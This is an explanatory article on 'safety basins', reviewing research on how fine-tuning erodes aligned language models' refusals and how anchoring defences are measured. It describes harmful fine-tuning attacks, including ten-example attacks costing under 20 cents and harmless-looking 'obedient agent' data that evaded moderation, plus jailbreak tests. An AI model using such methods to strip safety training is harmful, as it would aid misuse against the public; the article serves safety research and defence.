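# Safety basins in language models: why fine-tuning can make a safe model unsafe, and how anchoring methods try to prevent it

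## How further training can undo a model's safety training

A safety basin is a region of a language model's parameter space where the model keeps refusing harmful requests at about the same rate. Researchers proposed the idea in 2024 to explain a problem that came to light in 2023. After a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware or fraud, further training by someone else can weaken or remove those refusals, sometimes even when the new data contain nothing harmful. According to the basin account, the extra training pushes the model out of the basin, and the remedy is to keep it inside.

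### From base model to aligned model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a whole word or only part of one. The numbers in this computation that training can change are the model's weights. Most experiments in this field use open models with 1 to 9 billion weights, arranged in large matrices. All the weights can be written as one list, $\theta$, and each possible list is a point in parameter space. Training moves the model from one point to another.

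The rule for moving is gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts the training text; the usual one is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Each training step goes a short way in the opposite direction,

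$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. A step normally uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through all of them is an epoch.

Developers first run this procedure on an enormous body of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse anything. A second phase produces the aligned model, which follows instructions but declines harmful ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) collects the recipes for this second phase from developers' technical reports and shows that they vary. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, while Google trained Gemma 3 on another model's outputs and with reinforcement learning, in which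 a reward score guides changes to the weights.

Fine-tuning starts where alignment stops. A company that wants a customer-service assistant takes the aligned model and trains it on a few hundred or a few thousand of its own examples. With $u_i$ for a user's message, $s_i$ for the standing instructions that precede it (the system prompt) and $a_i$ for the desired answer, the procedure looks for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

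$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

This sum has no separate term for refusal. If the company's data include no harmful requests, the loss is the same whether or not the model would still refuse one, so any safety that survives does so as a side effect.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a more common alternative that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 weights, a rank of 8 makes $B$ 4096 by 8 and $A$ 8 by 4096. Together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, or one for every 256 original weights. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the aligned model. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which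 the matrix can change (eight, here), but not how far it can change in those directions.

### How researchers score refusal

The standard test is to send the model a list of harmful requests and measure the share it answers. Papers call this share the harmful score or the attack success rate (ASR), even when no one is attacking the model. The result depends on what counts as an answer.

Keyword matching, the quick method, counts an attack as successful if the output contains none of the phrases on a fixed list. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces a widely used list, which includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI" and "illegal". The method errs both ways. A model that explains a crime in full and adds that it is illegal passes as safe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes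 a model that was asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism. The model wrote an article concluding that there is no such link, but it was classed as harmful because it used no stock refusal phrase.

Alternatively, a second model can read the request and judge the answer. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the developer's usage policy and a scoring guide, and had it grade each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (does everything the user asked). Their harmfulness rate counts only answers graded 5. Cao and colleagues instead had their judge label each answer as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text.

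Judge models agree with people more often than keyword matching does. On one set of answers, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the WildGuard classifier matched the human consensus 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The choice of method can change a reported result substantially. Qi and colleagues scored one fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 both ways and got 44.55% from keywords and 31.8% from the judge. ASRs from papers with different scoring methods are therefore hard to compare, and a before-and-after difference under one method is more reliable than either number alone.

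### The result that set the problem

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested both models with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that the developers' policies prohibited. The table gives the harmfulness rates.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
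|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ within a column because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

The ten harmful examples were requests with compliant answers. Training GPT-3.5 on them cost less than 20 cents. For Llama-2, the batch size was ten, so five epochs took five steps of gradient descent, whereas making the model safe had taken thousands or millions of examples. The test requests did not overlap with the training requests, so the model had not merely memorised ten bad answers. The "obedient agent" examples contained no harmful content. They taught the model to use a new name and to begin its answers by eagerly promising to comply, and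 neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them.

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful, and neither was designed to do damage. Fine-tuning on them did less harm than fine-tuning on the harmful examples, but the harm appeared in every model and dataset that Qi and colleagues tried. It did not keep growing with more training. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell back to 23.0% after five epochs on Alpaca. Qi and colleagues suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering any request, including harmful ones.

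*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the Alpaca increase from 5.5% to 31.8% as a result for Llama-2-7B, but it is the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-2's figure rose to only 16.1%.

### Whether newer models still behave this way

The effect persists in newer models, though unevenly, even after developers have had three years to harden them. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight more recent chat models of 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% with LoRA on general instruction data, and to between 53% and 84% with full fine-tuning. The original model refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after 200 LoRA steps on 1,600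 Alpaca examples, it began a numbered plan.

The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. The same 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not remove that refusal, and across the eight models the mathematics and medical datasets mostly did no harm. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which lost 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K. Larger size gave only partial protection. Qwen3-32B still rose from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% on the instruction datasets.

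In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion weights for five epochs on tasks with checkable answers. Both 8B models finished about as safe as they had started, and only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, grew more harmful on average. The tasks were mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension, which are close to the kind of data that Cao and colleagues also found mostly harmless, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some of their models had learned to answer with a single letter, even when the question was harmful, and that the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Some of the safety loss reported in the literature may therefore be a loss of coherence.

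The effect of fine-tuning on harmful data is less disputed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) repeated the ten-example attack with LoRA, and Gemma-2-2B then answered more than 70% of harmful requests. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost its safety training in the same way.

### Landscapes, and two ways to measure movement

Five gradient steps are a very short walk. To ask why so short a walk can matter so much, researchers borrow the idea of a loss landscape, in which the weights are positions on a map and the loss is the height of the ground. Suppose a model had only two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its loss were

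$$L(u,v) = u^2 + 100\,v^2.$$

The loss is lowest at $u = v = 0$. Moving 0.1 along $u$ raises it by 0.01, while moving 0.1 along $v$ raises it by 1, a hundred times as much. The loss surface is a long trough with steep sides, so distance from the minimum is a poor guide to how much the loss has risen.

Researchers can't plot a landscape with 7 billion dimensions, so they plot slices of it. They choose a direction $d$, move the weights along it by an amount $\alpha$, and plot $L(\theta + \alpha d)$ against $\alpha$. Using two directions gives a surface. If ASR replaces the loss as the height, the plot is a slice of the safety landscape. Every shift in probability affects the loss, but a refusal test only records whether the model refused each request, so small shifts often leave the results unchanged. Chen and colleagues found flat-bottomed basins when they scored models by right and wrong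 answers, and smooth slopes with no flat bottom when they scored them by likelihood.

Distance in weights is only one way to say how far a model has moved. Another is to compare its outputs, for which the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are two probability distributions over the next word,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For example, an aligned model might start its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with probability 0.9 and with "Sure" with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning might change these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.31, so the order matters. A model that always picks its most likely word would still start with "I" after this change, so a test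 that checked only the first word would miss the drift.

The Fisher information matrix connects the two kinds of movement. It measures how strongly a small change of the weights in each direction alters the output probabilities, and its definition is the average, over the model's own outputs $x$, of the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by itself:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(x)^{\top}\right].$$

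For a small change of weights $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is roughly $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$. Take a toy model that refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-(2u+0.2v)})$, at a point where this equals 0.9. Then

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.036 \\ 0.036 & 0.0036 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $u$ by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.0018, and raising $v$ by 0.1 gives a hundredth of that. Raising $u$ by 0.1 while lowering $v$ by 1 gives none because the two changes cancel, even though the weights have moved about ten times as far. A real model also has some directions in which moving the weights changes its output and others in which it has little or no effect. The full matrix for a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries, which is far too many to work with, so any method that uses the matrix has to approximate it.

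### The basin hypothesis as three claims

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, coined the term "safety basin" and used it to explain what Qi and colleagues had found. Their explanation contains three claims, each of which could fail while the others held:

1. Around an aligned model's weights there is a region in which measured safety stays nearly constant.
2. Fine-tuning that damages safety does so by carrying the weights out of this region.
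3. Holding the model inside the region during fine-tuning preserves its safety.

Evidence that the basin exists comes from changing the model's weights, mostly in random directions, and testing it again, but fine-tuning does not change the weights at random. The trough above is nearly flat for a long way along $u$ but steep along $v$. Similarly, a basin can be wide in most directions even if five steps in a particular direction would make the model unsafe. We therefore need separate evidence to determine whether ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data moves a model out of the basin, and by what route.

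The important claim for a defence is that keeping a model inside the safety basin keeps it safe. If the basin is defined as the set of weights at which the model is safe, this claim is true by definition and can't be tested. It becomes testable only when "inside" is measured separately from safety, such as by a maximum distance from the aligned weights or a maximum KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts. Anchors, the penalties and constraints that tie a model to its safe starting point, have to rely on such measures, and a model can stay within the permitted distance and still answer harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank.

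## What a safety basin is and how it is measured

Peng and colleagues found the basin by adding random noise to every weight of an aligned model, asking it for help with 80 harmful tasks, and counting how often it complied. They then repeated the test with more noise. The measured width of a basin therefore depends a good deal on how they added the noise and counted compliance.

### Adding the noise

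For every weight in the model they drew a random number from a bell curve. Taken together, these numbers form a direction $d$ in parameter space. They then rescaled the direction one layer at a time:

$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weights of layer $i$, $d_i$ is the random numbers for that layer, and the double bars denote the norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. Take a layer with just two weights, 3 and 4, whose norm is 5. Suppose its random numbers are $(8, -6)$, with norm 10. Dividing them by 10 and multiplying by 5 gives $(4, -3)$. The model's weights then become $\theta + \alpha \hat d$, so $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the two weights to 3.4 and 3.7. At $\alpha = 1$, the added noise would have the same norm as the layer's original weights.

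The rescaling is needed because the raw size of a weight often means very little. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the output unchanged. Noise of a fixed size would disrupt the layer with small weights far more than the layer with large ones, so two models with identical behaviour would seem to have basins of different widths.

At each position the model answered the first 80 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. It always picked its most likely next word, so repeating a test gave the same answers. Peng and colleagues scored the answers by keyword matching. They took 20 steps along each axis, and their random-direction plots run from $\alpha = -0.5$ to $0.5$, so neighbouring points are about 0.05 apart.

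To get a surface, they added a second random direction. They didn't make the two perpendicular, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. By the formula they cite, the typical cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights.

### The flat floor and the steep edge

They mapped four open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. (Vicuna comes from Llama-2's base model, not from the aligned version.) In all four models, the ASR stayed close to zero near the original weights, but further out it rose "as steep as a step function". The basins differed in depth and width, and the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

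The researchers were surprised to find that the basin has a flat floor, meaning that small changes to the aligned weights, at least in random directions, do little damage to the model's safety. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was already known to ruin a model's refusals, so a small change in any direction might have been harmful.

Sample answers from Llama-2-7B-chat show what happens at the edge of the basin. At $\alpha = -0.25$, the model correctly added up a start-up's spending to \$12,000 but also began writing guidelines for creating and distributing viruses. At $\alpha = +0.25$, it refused the virus request but got confused about the spending. At $\pm 0.5$, it answered both prompts with strings of unrelated words. So the edge was closer on the negative side, and refusal didn't always fail before arithmetic.

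Keyword matching counts the word salad at $\pm 0.5$ as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. (It also made the opposite error with Llama-2's base model, which tended to repeat the system prompt when given the chat format, and this counted as a refusal.) Peng and colleagues therefore measured how fluent the perturbed model was on 80 ordinary prompts and found that it stayed fluent until $\alpha$ passed about 0.4 in either direction. The basin also appeared when they rescored the answers with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and when they repeated the test on the policy-based prompts from Qi and colleagues' study.

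This is decent evidence that the edge is a real loss of refusal, because it can come well before the text becomes incoherent. The high values beyond 0.4 are harder to interpret. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Llama Guard judge marked many meaningless answers as unsafe, so rechecking with a classifier from that family can't establish how much of the outermost region is dangerous and how much is just meaningless text.

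The plots are also less precise than they look. If a model answers none of 80 prompts, its true answer rate could still be nearly 4%, so the plots can only show that the floor is flat to within a few percentage points. The measured positions are 0.05 apart, so a rise spread across the whole gap between two of them looks almost vertical.

The basin's floor is flat only for plain requests. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts tuned to get past a particular model's refusals. They had only six such prompts for Llama-2, four of which worked, but some slightly perturbed versions of the model resisted them much better than the original did. This makes sense because attackers had fitted the prompts to the original model's exact weights. The shape of a basin therefore depends on the test prompts as well as the model.

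### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues proposed a single number called VISAGE, for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". The safety margin at a point is 100 minus the ASR in per cent, and VISAGE is the average margin over random moves of up to half of each layer's norm:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[\,100 - \text{ASR}(\alpha)\,\big], \quad \text{subject to } \text{ASR}(\alpha) < 100.$$

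They stopped at 0.5 because the models were completely broken beyond it. They averaged over three random directions, after finding with Llama-2 that three gave nearly the same result as eight.

The condition at the end is easy to miss and makes a large difference. Here is an invented curve with five points:

| $\alpha$ | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
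| Safety margin | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The five margins average 52. Taken literally, though, the condition excludes the two points where the ASR is 100, and the other three margins average 86.7. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth within the basin, which fits 86.7 better.

If that is the right reading, VISAGE hardly depends on the basin's width. Suppose one model refuses everything out to $\alpha = 0.4$, another refuses everything out to only $0.1$, and each answers everything beyond its limit. Both score 100, though the first basin is four times as wide. Peng and colleagues list width among the measures that future work could add. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats VISAGE as a measure of the basin's volume, which it would be only if the average included the broken points.

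The four models scored as follows, one random direction at a time.

| Model | ASR before any noise (520 prompts) | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.38% | 90.40 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.19% | 85.32 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 |

The models' starting ASRs are within 2.5 points of one another, but their VISAGE scores are 13 points apart, so VISAGE reflects something that an ordinary safety test misses. Part of what it reflects is the system prompt. An older Mistral model, v0.1, scored 74.11 with its default prompt, 20.78 with no prompt and 85.66 with Llama-2's prompt, a far wider range than the one between models. Llama-3 has no default prompt, and it ranked first using Llama-2's. With no system prompt, Llama-3 and Llama-2 scored almost the same, at 81.10 and 80.68.

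Llama-2's prompt lowered the safety scores of two models that Peng and colleagues tested. Mistral v0.2 fell from 82.04 to 73.69, and an older Vicuna fell slightly. These results contradict the researchers' conclusion that the prompt makes every model safer.

### What the fine-tuning test shows

If VISAGE measures how much room a model has before it becomes unsafe, fine-tuning should do less damage to models with higher scores. Peng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two of their four models on the harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' study, training all the weights for five epochs. The table gives the ASR on 80 prompts, with the ASR on all 520 in brackets.

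| Model | VISAGE as printed | 10 harmful examples | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 90.0% (85.2%) | 91.3% (90.2%) | 100% (95.4%) |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 95.0% (89.2%) | 97.5% (94.0%) | 100% (96.7%) |

Llama-2 has the higher score and usually the lower ASR, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence that VISAGE successfully measures risk. This evidence is very weak, because with only two models a random guess would get the order right half the time. The ASR before fine-tuning also gives the same order, without computing a landscape. And after fine-tuning on ten examples, the gap in ASR is only 4 or 5 points, which is too small to matter much to someone choosing between the models when both already answer more than 85% of harmful requests.

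The Vicuna score in this test, 73.26, is probably a mistake as well. A second table in the same paper gives 77.37 for the same model with the same default prompt. The opening figure of the published version lists 73.26 among the scores for two directions at once, in the position where Peng and colleagues' ranking would put Llama-2. With a score of 77.37, Vicuna is still behind, but the difference in VISAGE shrinks from 12 points to 8.

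In a later comparison, the model with the higher VISAGE score lost more safety when fine-tuned. Bach and colleagues computed scores of 78.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned both on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, the harmless instruction collection. Qwen's ASR rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, and Llama's from 3.2% to 9.8%. This doesn't refute VISAGE, because Bach and colleagues set the range of noise separately for each model, which makes the two scores hard to compare. But VISAGE has now correctly predicted which of two models would suffer more in one comparison out of two.

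VISAGE is better at describing a model after fine-tuning has damaged its safety. In both of Bach and colleagues' models, the fine-tuned versions with lower VISAGE scores also had higher ASRs. Some of that agreement is automatic, though, because the score includes the ASR at and near the centre of the landscape.

Peng and colleagues also tried to show the basin's role during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples for five epochs, saved the model after each one, and marked the saved models on a slice of the landscape. Each epoch took the model further from its starting point, and by the end it was outside the basin. The result could hardly have been different, because the slice passes through a safe model and an unsafe one. An edge has to lie somewhere between them, whatever made the second model unsafe.

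Adding 100 safe examples to the same 100 harmful ones prevented essentially all of the damage. After ten epochs of training on this mix, Llama-2 had an ASR of 0.2% and Vicuna 1.3%. After training on the harmful examples alone, both had an ASR of 100% on the shorter test. The 0.2% must come from the longer test, where it is one answer in 520, because one answer in 80 on the shorter test would already be 1.25%.

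Peng and colleagues attribute this to the safe examples keeping the models inside the basin. They may be right, but the only evidence that the models stayed inside is that they still refused harmful requests, so the explanation is circular. Training on safe answers also rewards those answers directly, so we would expect much the same result without the idea of a basin.

### Whether only safety forms a basin

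Peng and colleagues thought that the basin was specific to safety. They moved Llama-2-7B-chat's weights in a random direction and tested the model on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. The curves had different shapes and changed gradually, without a flat floor and sudden edge. In the paper's summary, they describe capability as highest at the original weights and declining slowly from there.

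Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an earlier version of the same work, they found basins for mathematics, code and general knowledge as well as for safety. A model performs almost exactly as before while its weights stay inside a basin, but the corresponding ability collapses once they leave it. Larger models had larger basins, across sizes from half a billion to 32 billion weights. In their account, pre-training creates a large basin of basic capability, and later training creates smaller basins inside it for particular skills, such as refusing.

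They attribute the conflict with Peng and colleagues to a difference in scoring. Their own basins turn into smooth slopes when they score by likelihood, the probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. They say Peng and colleagues scored capability by likelihood, which would explain why no basins appeared in those scores.

That explanation isn't quite right, because the slides that Peng and colleagues presented label the vertical axis of the capability plot "Accuracy", which is a count of right answers. A multiple-choice test may use likelihoods to identify the model's preferred option, but it then marks that option right or wrong, and the mark can stay unchanged just as a refusal can.

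Another explanation is that the test was too weak to show a basin. Guessing among four options scores about 25%, and the plotted accuracies all lay between 20% and 60%. Accuracy therefore had little room to fall, whereas ASR can rise from 0 to 100%. Peng and colleagues also report that Llama-2's algebra score peaked at $\alpha = 0.2$ and that it did slightly better on foreign policy at 0.15 than at its original weights. Noise a fifth the length of every layer is unlikely to improve a model's algebra, so these gains look like chance variation on a short test. They also fit poorly with the summary's description of a slow decline from a peak at the centre.

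Chen and colleagues have the stronger case here because they tested more skills and a much wider range of model sizes. The opposing evidence comes from one model with 7 billion weights, tested on three exam subjects. If Chen and colleagues are right, large models tolerate random noise in general, and refusing is one of the behaviours that survives it up to a point. The flat floor around an aligned model would then not be a product of safety training in particular.

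The nested picture also fits the Llama-2 sample at $\alpha = -0.25$, where the model could still add but no longer refused. It fits the sample at $+0.25$ less well, because there the model still refused but had trouble with the sum, though one word problem is a weak test of arithmetic.

### Whether the scoring creates the edge

If a basin disappears when safety is scored by likelihood, it may have been only an artifact of the original scoring method. A pass-or-fail test on a model that always picks its most likely word turns any gradual change into a jump. Suppose noise steadily reduces a model's preference for starting with a refusal, so that the probability of refusing is $1/(1+e^{-(4-16|\alpha|)})$.

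| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing | 98% | 92% | 69% | 31% |
| What the test records | refusal | refusal | refusal | answer |

This model changes gradually, but the test shows a flat floor and then a jump at $\alpha = 0.25$. The difference matters in practice because most chat services choose words partly at random. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a user who asked the same harmful question ten times would get an answer about three times, even though the landscape shows the model as perfectly safe.

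Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection. They gave a harmful prompt to perturbed models that always picked the most likely word, and the models still refused, but in different wording. The noise had therefore changed which words were most likely without ending the refusals. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the floor is flat only because the model keeps producing the same text. However, they showed this for only one prompt, and it doesn't address the invented model above, because a refusal can be reworded while its probability falls.

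The steepness of the edge is harder to explain as an effect of pass-or-fail scoring. That scoring makes the result for each prompt jump, but the landscape shows the average over 80 prompts. If the model started failing the prompts at distances spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.45, the average would rise gradually across that range and be only halfway up at 0.25. The average rises steeply only if the model starts failing most of the prompts at about the same distance, which no scoring rule can cause.

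So the objection probably holds for the floor of the basin, where a model may be getting steadily less safe in ways the test can't detect. It mostly fails for the edge, because something does go wrong there for many requests at roughly the same time.

### How many directions are flat

Three or eight random directions are very few for a space with billions of dimensions. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues state with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are flat when the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.01$.

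Testing a claim of this form takes relatively few random samples, because the number needed doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. If only 90% of directions were flat, the chance of drawing 44 flat ones in a row would be $0.9^{44}$, or just under 1%. Forty-four flat results in a row would therefore be strong evidence that more than 90% of directions are flat.

The size of the noise is more doubtful than the statistics. Elsewhere in the same paper, safety stays constant only up to 0.001, and coding ability has dropped to zero by 0.006. Those figures and a flat landscape at 0.01 can't all describe the same model, skill and scale. The noise values must also be converted before they can be compared with Peng and colleagues' plots, because $\sigma$ is an absolute amount and $\alpha$ is relative to the layer's weights. If those weights have a typical size $r$, then $\alpha$ is roughly $\sigma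 / r$. For example, if $r = 0.02$, noise of 0.01 would correspond to $\alpha = 0.5$, where Llama-2 produced incoherent text, and noise of 0.001 would correspond to $\alpha = 0.05$.

Even if the claim is exactly right, up to a tenth of all directions could be steep, and the direction of fine-tuning isn't random.

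## How far a model can move in different directions before it becomes unsafe

Even if safety stayed flat in every random direction tested, it could still drop steeply in a few others, and fine-tuning could move the model in one of those.

### Why random steps miss the dangerous directions

Suppose a model with 7 billion weights becomes unsafe as soon as it moves 0.02 along one particular direction $h$, and that nothing else affects its safety. Now add noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight. The norm of the whole change, or its total length, is

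$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.003 \times \sqrt{7\times 10^9} \approx 251.$$

But noise has no preferred direction, so its component along $h$ is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.003. That number would have to be nearly seven standard deviations from zero to reach the edge of the basin, which happens about once in 40 billion draws. The model therefore stays safe after practically every random step of length 251, although a step 12,500 times shorter along $h$ makes it unsafe.

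Even if there were a thousand more directions like $h$, the odds of finding one at random would hardly change. The confidence test for Qwen2.5-7B uses random directions, so it would miss all of them.

Chen and colleagues' plots show no directions that lower a model's loss, though some must exist because fine-tuning can improve a model. The researchers use the same geometry to answer this objection, arguing that such directions are very sparse and that a random direction is almost perpendicular to all of them.

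### A cliff in the worst direction

Chen and colleagues searched for the change to a model's weights that did the most damage. They took gradient steps that raised the loss, and kept the change to a fixed length so that they could compare it with random noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety had all collapsed by the first step on the plot.

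It is unclear how far the model can move before it becomes unsafe, because the damage was already complete at the smallest step plotted. If the points are spaced as in the paper's table for random noise, that step has a length of about 42. Fine-tuning on harmful data can move a model hundreds of times less than that, and the plot doesn't show whether such a short move would make the model unsafe.

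Chen and colleagues say that harmful fine-tuning moves a model in nearly this worst direction, which would explain why ten examples are enough to ruin its refusals. Their own fine-tuning results fit this only partly, because moving in the worst direction destroys every ability, while the harmful fine-tuning they tested removed the refusals and left the other abilities intact. That result is more useful to an attacker, who needs a model that can still write code to get help with malware.

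### Three ways of fine-tuning the same model

For these results, they took three models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, drew a line from the original through each one, and tested points along the line. They call the first case "benign" fine-tuning, by which they mean training on data similar to the original training data. (Elsewhere in the literature, and here, the word covers any data without harmful content.)

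- Qwen2.5-7B-1M is an official further-trained version. Along this line, the landscape resembled the one for random noise, with a broad basin for safety.
- One epoch on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, gave a narrower and sharper basin.
- Ten steps on AdvBench, the set of harmful instructions, gave a line along which safety collapsed quickly. The model had learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is".

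This is good evidence that the distance to the edge of the safety basin depends on what the model is learning. The third case is slightly less reliable than the others because the safety test also came from AdvBench, so the training data may have included some of the test requests.

The three plots can't show how far each model really moved, because Chen and colleagues stretched every line to the length of random noise. They report the actual distances separately:

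| Change from the aligned Qwen2.5-7B | Length |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Return to the base model | 25.98 |
| Official 1M version | 152.06 |
| Random noise, $\sigma = 0.003$ | 250.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a separately trained model | 1,820.83 |

Chen and colleagues treat 250.99 as the size of the basin and conclude that all common fine-tuning stays inside it. They take this as confirmation that fine-tuning within the basin preserves a model's abilities. However, one of their own examples, a DeepSeek model distilled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had moved 358.99 from its starting point, which is outside the basin by that measure.

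The table doesn't support that conclusion. The base model, which was never trained to refuse, is at a distance of only 26 from the aligned model, about a tenth of the supposed radius, so a sphere of that radius can't be a safety basin. The harmful fine-tuning moved the model less than 1/3000 of the radius, so a rule that kept fine-tuning within a distance of 251 would allow practically any fine-tuning.

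### The narrow safety basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, replaced the single radius with two. The first applies along the alignment direction, the difference between the aligned model's weights and the base model's:

$$d_{\text{aligned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

The second applies along a harmful direction. They find this by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples and subtracting the weights it started with:

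$$d_{\text{harm}} = \theta_{\text{harm}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}}.$$

With $S$ for the ASR and hats for rescaled directions, the narrow safety basin is the set of moves $(\alpha, \beta)$ for which

$$S(\theta + \alpha\,\hat d_{\text{aligned}} + \beta\,\hat d_{\text{harm}}) \le S_{\text{threshold}}, \quad |\alpha| \le \epsilon_1, \quad |\beta| \le \epsilon_2, \quad \epsilon_1 \gg \epsilon_2.$$

The model can move a long way along the alignment direction but only a short way along the harmful one before its attack success rate (ASR) passes a given limit. This result covers only the plane in parameter space that contains those two directions, because all 20 lines that Yang and colleagues tested for each plot lie in that plane.

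They followed Peng and colleagues' method, with the same 80 prompts and keyword matching but finer steps. For the harmful direction they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The longest tolerated moves were:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

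These numbers are almost certainly fractions of each layer's norm, so 0.1287 means a change with about 13% of the norm of the layer's weights. Yang and colleagues also describe their directions as having a total norm of 1, but if that were the scale, their random-noise plot would stop at a norm of 0.5, hundreds of times too small to reach the edge of a basin.

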